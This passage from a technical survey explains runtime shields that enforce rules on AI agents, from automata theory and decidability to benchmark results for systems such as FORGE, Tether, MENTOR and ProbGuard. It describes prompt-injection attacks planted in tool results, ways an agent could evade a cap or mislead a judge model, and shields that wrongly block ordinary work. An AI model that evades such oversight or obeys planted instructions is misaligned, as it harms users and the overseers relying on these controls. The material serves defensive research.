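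With, say, 95% confidence, all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals. If they do, every policy the shield allows breaks the rule with probability at most ε. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink, and the best reward achievable under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy.

Samples alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible, because it may be rare. The designer must therefore know which transitions exist, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, if the outcomes already seen have a total probability greater than one minus the minimum, there can be no others.

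The tests covered two versions of each of three small environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, but with very few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Shields based on simple estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level when samples were few. These experiments are a rough check because each evaluation used only 15 episodes.

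Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took their samples from a simulator, so an engineer who does the same also has to trust the simulator. The environment must stay the same after sampling. If the company's reviewer goes on holiday, 1,000 earlier prompt answers are weak evidence about the next read.

### Continuous states

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) describes shields for robots whose position and speed are real numbers. The rules are written in an extension of LTL that can compare and add real numbers. Before the robot runs, the method checks that the rules are realizable, meaning the shield will always have an allowed action whatever the sensors report.

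In general, this check is undecidable. A natural model of motion sets the new position to the previous position plus the last action. A variable that updates from its own previous value can store unlimited information, so the check may never finish. This problem comes from the rules and the environment model, so it arises even when the check doesn't involve the agent's policy.

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using a restricted set of formulas, which they call the anticipation fragment. For example, if the robot must not return to a region within a fixed number of steps, the designer divides the space into finitely many regions and replaces the equation for the position with statements of the form "if x + a lies in region r, the robot will be in r at the next step". The formula no longer refers to previous values, and the check becomes decidable. This method can't handle random motion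 because the current state and action must completely determine the relevant part of the next state.

The realizability check rejected one rule because of a problem that never occurred in 500 test episodes. The rule stopped a robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat an action in the same place if that action was among its last 100. The software sorted actions into 30 groups, so a robot that stayed in one place long enough could use up all of them and have no allowed action left.

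Using rules that passed, Kim and colleagues tested five navigation agents. Four of them sensed obstacles with laser beams and collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield. Adding the shield eliminated these collisions. It also raised the best agent's success rate from 87% to 92%, because it broke up loops and chose the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. The fifth agent received no laser data and collided in 78% of runs without a shield, but in only 1% with the full shield.

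For the modelled robot, the guarantee again holds with certainty. The remaining collisions happened because the beams did not cover every direction, and Kim and colleagues write that more beams would prevent them.

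## Rules about data, and where undecidability returns

The office assistant's alphabet has four symbols, so its rule fits in a table with twelve entries. An assistant that moves money has no such alphabet, because every transfer names a recipient and an amount. Ray gives the email-and-payments assistant these two rules, among others:

- Transfers to any one recipient on any one day must not add up to more than a cap c.
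- After the user revokes access, the assistant must send nothing more.

The second rule needs only two states, whatever the messages contain. The first requires a separate total for each recipient, so no finite automaton is large enough if the assistant can pay an unlimited number of recipients.

### Registers and counters

Automata for such rules still have finitely many control states, but they also have memory for data. A register holds one data value, such as a name, which the automaton can compare with later values. Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced register automata in 1994. One of Ray's examples is the rule that a user must authenticate before getting access. On `authenticate(p)`, the automaton stores p in its register. On `access(q)`, it moves to Bad unless q is the stored name. One register is enough even if the number of names is unlimited, because the automaton only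 has to store the latest one.

A counter holds a whole number. Ray's automata can have a separate counter for every key, where a key is a data value or a combination of several, such as a recipient and a day. Every counter starts at zero, and the software creates it only when its key first appears. With a cap of $100, a shield for the first rule works like this:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Shield's response | Total after |
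|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to Ana, Monday | 0 | Execute | 60 |
| $90 to Ben, Monday | 0 | Execute | 90 |
| $50 to Ana, Monday | 60 | Refuse | 60 |
| $40 to Ana, Monday | 60 | Execute | 100 |
| $50 to Ana, Tuesday | 0 | Execute | 50 |

The counters never need resetting, because each new day has a new key. The day has to come from a trusted clock, since an assistant that could set the day itself could evade the cap by starting a new count at any time.

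Unlike a DFA, this shield needs more memory as the number of keys grows. Lookup time grows only with the logarithm of that number, and the software can delete yesterday's totals if the clock never runs backwards. The same kind of memory, with one yes-or-no flag per person, is enough to enforce the earlier rule that the assistant may write only to people who have written to it first.

### What a shield can enforce when actions carry data

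Call a finite trace a good prefix if it is not a bad prefix, so that some continuation still complies. Ray's Theorem 1 is about shields that must decide on each action before it takes effect. A shield built from a given type of automaton can enforce a specification soundly and transparently exactly when

- the specification is a safety property, and
- an automaton of that type recognises its good prefixes.

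The theorem leaves out only the empty specification, which no trace satisfies.

One direction reuses the enforcement loop, in which the shield runs the automaton and refuses any action that would lead to Bad. The earlier proofs of soundness and transparency still work because they do not depend on the number of states being finite.

The other direction takes two steps. First, suppose the specification is not a safety property. Then some violating trace x₁x₂x₃… has no bad prefix, so for every t, some compliant trace begins with x₁…xₜ. Let the assistant propose the violating trace one action at a time. When it proposes xₜ, the actions so far are also the start of a compliant trace, and transparency forbids interfering with that trace. The shield therefore has to allow xₜ. This holds for every t, so the shield allows the whole violating trace and is not sound.

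Second, any sound and transparent shield can be used as a recogniser for good prefixes. We feed it a finite trace as a series of proposals and accept the trace if the shield allows all of them. Transparency makes the shield allow every good prefix, because each one has a compliant continuation. Soundness makes it refuse at least one proposal in every bad prefix. The recogniser uses the same registers and counters as the shield, so it is an automaton of the same type.

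Ray shows that a shield gains nothing here from making random choices or from replacing actions instead of blocking them. If the shield may be any program, it can enforce exactly the safety properties whose good prefixes an algorithm can recognise. This agrees with the conditions that Basin and colleagues found, in the case where the shield can prevent every action.

The theorem's guarantee depends on some facts that registers and counters cannot determine. For example, another of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Something else has to determine whether a text contains personal information, and the guarantee holds only if its answer is right.

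The theorem also requires an automaton for the good prefixes, and a rule written in logic doesn't always yield one. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) extends LTL to express rules about data, such as that an Android app must never text a number outside the user's contacts. An algorithm can check in polynomial space whether the trace so far satisfies such a formula. But it is undecidable whether a finite trace is a bad prefix, because that depends on all its possible continuations.

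Bauer and colleagues therefore build a monitor that raises no false alarms but misses some bad prefixes. A shield based on it would block only actions that make a violation unavoidable, but it might allow some of them.

### Payments that need a later confirmation

Suppose the company requires a `confirm` at some point after every `pay`. Like the earlier rule that every request is eventually answered, this rule has no bad prefixes, so by Theorem 1 no shield of Ray's kind can enforce it.

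The conflict appears at the first `pay`. If the shield allows it and no confirmation ever arrives, the run breaks the rule. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the compliant trace `pay confirm`. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because an equivalent payment could also go unconfirmed and any other action would change the compliant trace.

An edit automaton avoids the conflict by holding the payment until the `confirm` arrives. Ray argues that it can't do this when payments are irreversible, because nobody can retract a payment that has gone out. That seems right only for some payments, since the automaton can still hold an irreversible payment before sending it.

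If a manager can confirm a pending payment, the company can require the `confirm` to come before the payment, which is a safety property that a shield can enforce. But if the confirmation is the recipient's receipt, holding the payment back fails, as it did with the held-back `read`, because the receipt can't exist until the money arrives.

### A rule that no algorithm can analyse

A rule's author will want to check it for mistakes before relying on it. A basic check is whether any trace can violate the rule. If none can, the shield will never refuse anything, so the rule gives no protection. For a DFA, this check only requires searching for a path from the start state to Bad.

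Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no algorithm can make this check for all rules if the automata may have two counters that go down as well as up and that the automaton can test for zero. The proof uses two-counter machines, which Marvin Minsky showed can simulate any Turing machine. The program of such a machine is a numbered list of instructions, and apart from "halt" there are only two kinds:

- add 1 to a counter and go to a given line;
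- if a counter is zero, go to one line; otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.

Both counters start at zero. Whether the machine ever halts is undecidable. Given any such machine, we can write a rule about just two actions, `tick` and `safe`:

1. The rule's automaton has one state for each line of the program, and its two counters are the machine's counters.
2. Each `tick` carries out the instruction on the current line and moves to the next one.
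3. From any line except "halt", `safe` leads to a state where everything is allowed from then on.
4. The "halt" line is the Bad state.

Some trace violates this rule if and only if the machine halts. So an algorithm that decides whether a rule can ever be violated would solve the halting problem for these machines.

For example, take a machine with counters A and B and this program:

- Line 1: add 1 to A and go to line 2.
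- Line 2: add 1 to A and go to line 3.
- Line 3: if A is zero, halt; otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to line 4.
- Line 4: add 1 to B and go to line 3.

The machine counts A up to 2, moves the 2 to B and halts on the seventh step. The shield for the corresponding rule allows six ticks and refuses the seventh. If one letter is changed so that line 4 adds to A instead of B, the machine subtracts 1 and adds it back forever, and the shield never refuses anything. It is easy to work out by hand whether a program this short halts, but no general method can do this for all programs.

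Running the shield is easy in both cases. At each `tick`, it looks up the current line and tests or changes one counter. The action `safe` guarantees that every state except Bad has a compliant continuation. If `tick` were the only possible step, even the empty trace would be a bad prefix whenever the machine halts, so the shield would have to solve the halting problem before allowing the first tick.

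Here the shield enforces the company's rule perfectly, but undecidability prevents the company from checking the rule itself, just as it earlier prevented the company from checking the assistant's policy. The alphabet has only two symbols, so unlimited data is not the cause.

It is also undecidable whether two such rules forbid the same traces, because comparing a rule with one that forbids nothing would show whether any trace can violate it, and no algorithm can decide that. So an engineer who simplifies a rule can't count on software to confirm that the new version is equivalent to the original.

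In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić use a logic that adds data and time limits to LTL. Their shield can suppress some events, cause others and only observe the rest. They found that whether such a shield can enforce a given rule is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every rule in the logic.

They avoid this by restricting how rules are written. Every violation must involve either an event the shield can suppress, such as a door opening, or the absence of an event it can cause, such as a door closing.

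Hublet and colleagues prove that every enforceable rule that depends only on the past and present has an equivalent in the restricted form. The restriction therefore doesn't reduce expressive power for these rules, although whoever writes the rule has to find the equivalent by hand. Checking that a rule has this form also doesn't detect rules that nothing can violate, since the rest of the formula can be arbitrarily complicated.

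### Counters that only grow

Caps and rate limits don't need counters that go down. Ray's Theorem 7 describes a class of rules that includes them and that an algorithm can analyse. The main restrictions are:

- Counters never decrease.
- Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current action, with a fixed number. It never compares two counters.
- An action that names a key reads and changes only that key's memory.
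- If a rule has several parts, each part works without consulting the others.

An algorithm can then decide in polynomial space whether any trace violates the rule. A plain search might never end, because totals can grow forever and the assistant can pay any number of people. Ray removes these two sources of infinity separately.

The first step is to cap the counters. If C is the largest number that the rule compares a counter with, the analysis stores min(n, C + 1) instead of the true value n. Suppose that once a recipient's total for the day is over $100, each further transfer needs clearance. C is then 100, so the stored total never exceeds 101:

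| Transfer | True total | Stored total | Over $100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60 | 60 | No |
| $40 | 100 | 100 | No |
| $5,000 | 5,100 | 101 | Yes |
| $20 | 5,120 | 101 | Yes |

The stored total always gives the same answer as the true one. Once the total passes 100, it can never come back down, so its exact size no longer affects the answer. Capping it therefore doesn't change the rule, whereas the company's earlier cap on unused clearances changed it slightly.

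This would not work with refunds. True totals of $150 and $110 are both stored as 101. After a $45 refund, the true totals are $105 and $65, so only the first is still over the limit, but the stored values are still identical.

The second step handles the unlimited number of recipients. If a trace breaks the rule for Ana, deleting every action that names someone else leaves a shorter trace that still breaks it, because those actions never changed Ana's memory. The analysis therefore only needs to follow one representative recipient, who has 102 possible stored totals under the clearance rule.

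The number of combinations can still be very large. With three overall quotas of 1,000 each, the counters alone have about a billion combinations. But each one fits in 30 bits, and a search can save memory by recomputing combinations instead of storing all those it has visited. The analysis therefore needs only polynomial space, though it may take exponential time.

The ban on comparing counters is necessary even if they only grow. Two growing counters can represent one that goes up and down, with one counting the additions and the other the subtractions. The original counter is zero exactly when the two are equal. With two such pairs and a test for equality, a rule could again simulate any two-counter machine.

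Ray's class covers authentication before access, spending caps, rate limits and the ban on sending after revocation. It excludes a rule that no recipient may get more than half of the day's total, which compares two counters. It also excludes the earlier rule that each clearance allows one message, because the number of unused clearances goes down.

That last exclusion is cautious, because the clearance rule needs only one such counter. A counter is a simple form of stack, and algorithms can search automata that have one stack. Ray acknowledges that larger decidable classes exist.

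### Turning data into markers

Another way to keep rules analysable is to remove the data before it reaches the rule's automaton. Alpay and Alpay (2026) do this for web servers in *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity*. A web request often passes through a front-end server and then a back-end server, and each separately determines where one request ends and the next begins. If their results differ, an attacker can hide a second request inside the first.

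In this model, several layers of software examine each request and emit markers from a fixed, finite set. One marker means that the end of the request is ambiguous, and another means that two servers have read the request differently. The rule forbids certain patterns of markers, such as the first marker followed at any later point by the second. Once the layers have produced the markers, the software no longer needs to compare lengths or addresses.

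Their Theorem 6 turns any regular set of forbidden marker patterns into a deterministic automaton that makes the decisions. The construction takes a DFA for the forbidden patterns, swaps its accepting and rejecting states, and makes it ignore everything that isn't a marker. In the worked example, which has three forbidden patterns, the automaton tracks which of four markers have appeared and whether a violation has occurred, so it needs at most 2⁵ = 32 states.

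Alpay and Alpay find much the same limit on enforcement as Ray. A regular specification on finite traces is enforceable exactly when every prefix of an allowed trace is also allowed. For example, a DFA can check whether every risk marker in a finished trace is later followed by a challenge to the user. But no shield can enforce this rule without delaying or changing compliant traces, for the same reason as with `pay` and `confirm`.

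If finite automata describe the attacks under consideration and the traces that count as harmful, and a finite-state program translates traces into markers, then every component is finite-state. An algorithm can therefore decide whether any harmful trace gets past the rule and, if one does, produce a shortest example.

The layers have to run in the right order. In the worked example, the layer that compares the servers' readings emits its marker only if the ambiguity marker is already there. If this layer runs first, it emits nothing, and the same automaton accepts the same attack.

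This approach works less well for the payments assistant. If a layer emitted the marker `over cap`, the automaton would need only two states. But the layer would have to add up payments to an unlimited number of recipients, which a finite-state program can't do. The decidable check therefore wouldn't cover the part of the software most likely to contain a mistake.

### Checking rules for mistakes

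Designers of practical rule languages face the same trade-off. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between making a language expressive and making it fast, safe and analysable. Cedar is Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what. Software can translate these rules into logical formulas that a solver always decides correctly. Answering questions about the rules in the paper's example applications took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

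Amazon now uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the language leaves out loops and stateful operations, and gives examples of mistakes that the analysis can find:

- A rule permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it never permits anything. Its author meant "or".
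- A rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, which is every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers and overrides it.

The analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In one example, a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. The rule's author then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new version permits more discounts, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. It allows a discount on a limited-edition order of 73 items, which the old version did not.

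Because Cedar rules keep no state, each rule applies to one request at a time. A rule can keep every refund below $500, but it can't by itself stop an agent from making ten refunds of $499 or record that the office assistant has read a file. Other software would have to store the refund total, or a flag showing that the file was read, and supply it with each request. The analysis would not check that software.

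Even very simple rules need checking, particularly if a language model writes them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model translate companies' written instructions into rules, each made of a condition from a fixed list and the tools it applies to. Their checks compare the names of conditions, tools and arguments, without using a solver or another model. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop.

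The shop's instruction to start by authenticating the user became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The checks detect this problem within a single rule, but not when two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis can't decide whether a valid rule captures what the organisation intended. Yu and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that told its agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed the static checks, and the researchers found the mistake only when they replayed recorded conversations against it. The rule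 would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task.

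## Shields on language-model agents and what tests found

A language model only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which specifies a tool and its arguments, and the software around the model executes the call. A shield intercepts the call before the software executes it and translates it into a symbol of the rule's alphabet. For the office assistant, any call that emails someone outside the company becomes `send`. The shield then applies the enforcement loop to that symbol. It may allow the call, block it, replace it with a safe one, or hold it until a person decides. If it blocks the call, it usually returns a short explanation in place of the tool's result, for the model to read before writing its next step.

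### One call through AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other people called Bob. The rule is triggered by any transfer, checks whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member and, if so, asks the user.

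When the model writes the transfer call, AgentSpec intercepts it inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. The call matches the trigger, so AgentSpec runs the check, a short Python function that returns true or false. If the money is going to the son, the function returns false and the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise AgentSpec pauses and asks the user to approve or cancel the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it propose another action.

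The transfer rule needs no memory because earlier actions don't affect it. A check function can read the run so far, but the language has no states, so an author would have to program the memory by hand to enforce the office assistant's rule.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested how much it helps a shield to remember earlier calls. They wrote nine attacks on an agent that plans medical evacuations. In most of them, the violation comes from a combination of calls that look harmless one at a time. They also built a check in the style of AgentSpec that judged each call alone. It let six of the nine attacks through and refused calls in three of nine legitimate runs, because it could not tell whether anyone had authorised a release earlier. Their own shield, which keeps a history of calls,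 stopped all nine attacks and refused no legitimate calls. They designed the attacks around their own rules, so the gap between the two may differ on other attacks.

### Tracking data through files and agents

Translating a call into a symbol is hard when the agent types commands, since a single command can run a script that does almost anything. *Tether* describes a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds outgoing network requests. The system records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into abstract actions of eleven kinds, such as `copy` and `uploadNet`. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both.

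Suppose the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. Its state includes a sensitivity label for every file, and copying the inventory also copied its label to the report. One rule therefore covers a leak through any number of intermediate files. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if none did.

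Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, follow information between agents as well. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow to every later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One of them is

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

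This rule blocks an action `a` if it sends data outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so taint passes along dependency chains of any length. The graph is finite, so the check always terminates.

FORGE assumes that anything a model writes depends on everything in the message history it was given. A five-state DFA could therefore enforce the rule above for a single agent that always sees its whole history. Four states would record which of the two kinds of data the agent has read, and the fifth would be Bad. The graph is more useful with several agents, because an agent that never received the secret can still send messages even when another agent cannot.

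### Duties that the agent has not yet met

After a shield blocks a call, an agent may fail to work out what to do next, and some agents repeat the blocked call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes the strategy templates from the earlier liveness shield for robots and adapts them to agents that follow written procedures. In the paper's example, a company's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. The agent must also eventually make the booking, which MENTOR records as an open duty.

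On its own, "eventually book" has no bad prefixes. But an agent's run normally ends, and MENTOR treats ending it as an action called `done`, which it blocks while a duty is unmet. Finishing without a booking then becomes a bad prefix, so the duty becomes a safety rule.

A trip from Toronto to Chicago might go like this:

- The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the manual, and suggests checking the distance.
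- The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, so flights are allowed. MENTOR adds a reminder that the booking is still open.
- The agent tries to book a business-class flight. MENTOR blocks this, because nobody gave an urgent reason, and suggests economy.
- The agent books an economy seat. The duty is now met, and the agent may finish.

MENTOR stops refusing `done` after a set number of calls, so it can't guarantee that a stubborn agent completes the task.

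MENTOR can also work inside the model if the developer has access to the model's probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can lead only to unsafe tools and raises it for tokens that begin a useful call, with a larger boost each time the agent passes up that call. MENTOR still checks complete calls, because two arguments can each look acceptable but break a rule when combined.

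### Acting on a predicted violation

A shield that blocks only the last action of a bad prefix can act too late for a physical system. The safety game solves this with a model of everything the environment might do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a model from recorded runs.

Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts led to each other one, which gives a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. While the robot works, ProbGuard uses the chain to estimate the probability that the run will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a set limit, such as 0.86 against a limit of 0.9, ProbGuard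 adds a warning to the language model's prompt, which may lead the robot to turn off the stove before leaving. In this mode ProbGuard is a monitor rather than a shield, because it never blocks an action. A stricter setting halts the robot.

A safety game's winning region depends on the agent's best possible behaviour, whereas ProbGuard's chain models how the agent usually behaves. ProbGuard will therefore issue a warning for a robot that often leaves the stove on, even when the robot could easily switch it off.

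For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown automaton. One traffic rule requires a car to start within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. With ten time steps a second, the automaton has 103 states: one for "no duty pending", 101 for the countdown and one for a violation. In seven simulated driving scenarios, the least strict setting gave warnings between 0.01 seconds, too short to be of practical help, and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The strictest setting gave up to 38.66 seconds, but the least strict one raised no false alarms. The researchers learned each chain from only 30 runs, far fewer than their accuracy theorem requires, so these figures come without a guarantee.

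### Results with and without a shield

The table gives some of the results that Wang and colleagues, Palumbo and colleagues, and Anand and colleagues report for agents run with and without the system, along with similar results from *ProbGuard*. Each arrow points from the result without the system to the result with it.

| System | Agent and test | Violations | Task success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
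| AgentSpec | Household robot (model not named), SafeAgentBench | Up to 79% of tasks in a hazard category → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% | 1.1 ms per check |
| FORGE | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks succeed | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 s per run |
| FORGE | GPT-4.1, drug-safety research | 40 → 0 unauthorised queries | 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 → 67.3 s per run |
| FORGE | Three models, airline customer service | Not counted separately | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 → 70.7 s per run |
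| MENTOR | GPT-5.4 mini, airline rules | Counted as task failures | 34% → 61% | Negligible |
| ProbGuard | GPT-4o-mini, household robot | Down by 65% | Down by 20% | Under 50 ms |

MENTOR's figures are the probability that all five attempts at a task succeed, which is much harder than succeeding once. Both agents compared in the first FORGE row had a simple defence, in which the software repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results.

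AgentSpec scored perfectly on household hazards, which is less surprising given that the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of those hazards. In another test, they gave a programming agent 750 risky tasks. It tried to run code in 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 that passed, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, as a user would, and approved about one in six as harmless.

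FORGE lowered task success on AgentDojo but raised it in airline customer service. The difference seems to come from what counts as success. An airline agent that cancels a booking against the rules has failed the task, and if FORGE blocks the cancellation, the agent has a chance to correct the mistake. On AgentDojo, the agent often has to act on information from emails or websites, which FORGE treats as untrusted. A stricter set of rules, which banned all consequential actions after any contact with untrusted content, reduced successful attacks slightly further, to 0.6%, but cut task success to 33.2%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81%.

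The shields take very little time to run. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median time for a verdict was 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Most of the extra seconds come after a refusal, when the model has to read the explanation and try something else. In the drug-safety test, for example, FORGE blocked 40 unapproved database queries. The agents then asked a supervising agent for approval and repeated the queries.

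MENTOR's guidance seems to help more than blocking alone. On a set of operations tasks with Gemma 4, an open model, the five-run success rate was 51% without a shield, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The comparison is reasonably fair because the same translation process produced the rules for both shields. MENTOR's benefit varied by model. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%.

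*Tether* reports a test that replayed recorded runs of programming agents. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Most of the false alarms came from agents editing protected files when the task had not asked them to. Another 17 came from searches that opened secret files without necessarily using their contents.

The researchers ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to judge proposed commands, on the same recordings. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, it caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave the model Tether's exact rules and labels, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs and caught 89.2% of the harmful ones. The model applied the list of permitted internet addresses inconsistently. It also could not detect harm hidden inside a script, because it saw only the command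 that launched the script.

Tether's perfect score comes from a test that included only runs in which Tether could trace every action. The researchers also refined the rules on benchmark runs until the rules stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new tasks. No rule about data flow can catch runs that can be judged only by reading their content, such as one in which an agent makes a malicious change to a file it is allowed to edit. These made up about 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other.

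### What a refusal costs

It is hard to separate a shield's effect from luck when an agent behaves randomly, so Kekatos and colleagues also tested their shield with a deterministic planner, an ordinary program that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The planner is programmed to get an urgent casualty and the casualty's medical record to a hospital as fast as possible, but it has no information about the rules on who may receive the record. If the shield blocks the destination, the planner tries the next hospital. If the shield blocks the action because an authorisation is missing, the planner requests the authorisation and tries again.

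Over 400 simulated missions, the results were:

| | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The shield blocked at least one call in 308 missions. In 248 of them, the planner still delivered the record within the rules, typically after two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. In the other 60, no permitted hospital was reachable, so the rules allowed no delivery and the planner stopped.

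The recovery rate depends on the planner, which had a programmed response to each kind of refusal, whereas a language model has to work out its own. Kekatos and colleagues ran a small test with Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop, using twelve missions in each condition. When the inputs contained a planted instruction, the agent broke the rules in six missions without the shield and in none with it. When there was no planted instruction, the agent broke the rules in only one of the twelve unshielded missions, but the shield still refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission. Twelve missions are too few for precise rates, but the refusals suggest that much of a shield's disruption can fall on ordinary work.

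### When a model decides which symbol applies

The automaton's table lookups are always correct, but one wrong input symbol can affect many later decisions. Suppose the company relaxes its rule so that only files with private data trigger the ban on messages. A classifier then decides whether opening a file counts as `read` or `other`. If it misses a salary file, the automaton stays in Clean, and the shield allows every message until the agent opens another file that the classifier recognises as private. If it wrongly flags the lunch menu, the shield blocks every message until the reviewer responds.

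The risk of missing a violation also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge misses each violation independently with probability 5%, an agent that attempts ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through.

Ray measured how well 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers could separate 35 attacker goals from 97 legitimate requests. Given one of each, the weakest model or classifier scored the attacker's goal as more suspicious 66% of the time and the best 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

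Each judge gives a score, so a designer must also choose the score at which the shield blocks. Ray used a standard calibration method, which sets this threshold from known violations so that the expected miss rate stays within a target. At a target of 5%, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything, partly because the sample was small. The method needs at least 19 known violations to certify 5%, however good the judge is, and each calibration used only about half of the 35. At a target of 10%, a shield using Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

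Context can matter more than the wording of an action. In another test, Ray showed judge models pairs of identical tool calls with identical instructions. The instruction came from the user in one call and from untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. Anyone who can influence the text a judge reads may also be able to mislead it, so error rates on ordinary cases can't be relied on under attack.

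A shield can limit the damage from uncertain judgements by handling them separately from certain ones. Kekatos and colleagues built a shield that always refuses when a violation is definite, but can refer the case to a person when only a fallible component suspects one. MENTOR instead has its labelling model pick a label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list, and ordinary code does the rest. Anand and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for this. Small open models did badly at first, but one with 4 billion parameters matched GPT-4.1 mini after further training on GPT-4.1's labels for a single domain.

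### Why unshielded logs are a poor guide

Ray tested a fallible judge on a working agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that attempted AgentDojo tasks while its tools returned text meant to redirect it.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

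The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of the agent's attempted actions. The larger judge interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. Both judges are tiny compared with current leading models, and the agent failed most tasks even without a shield, so these figures can't be used to predict how stronger systems would perform. They do show that a low rate of successful attacks is hard to interpret without the share of calls blocked.

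Ray also compared the same 389 attacked tasks with and without each judge. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unshielded run and 5 succeeded only in the shielded run. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking caused some attacks to succeed, because the agent reads the refusal, which changes what it proposes next. If the agent's replies also vary at random between runs, some of these differences may be unrelated to the shield.

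Ray proves that no method can work out the best possible trade-off between safety and blocking from unshielded logs and the judge's error rates alone. The proof uses a pair of agents like these two office assistants. Without a shield, each reads a file, sends a message and stops. When a shield refuses the message, one assistant stops, while the other rewrites it and tries again, which gives a fallible judge another chance to make a mistake. This difference does not appear in the unshielded logs because they contain no refusals.

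When Tether blocks a command in a recorded run, the rest of the recording still comes from an agent whose command succeeded. Replays can therefore show whether a shield catches the first violation and how often it interrupts harmless runs, but not whether the agent would have recovered or finished its task. ProbGuard has a related problem. Its Markov chain comes from runs without warnings, so the chain's probabilities may be wrong once a warning changes the agent's behaviour.

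### Who writes the rules

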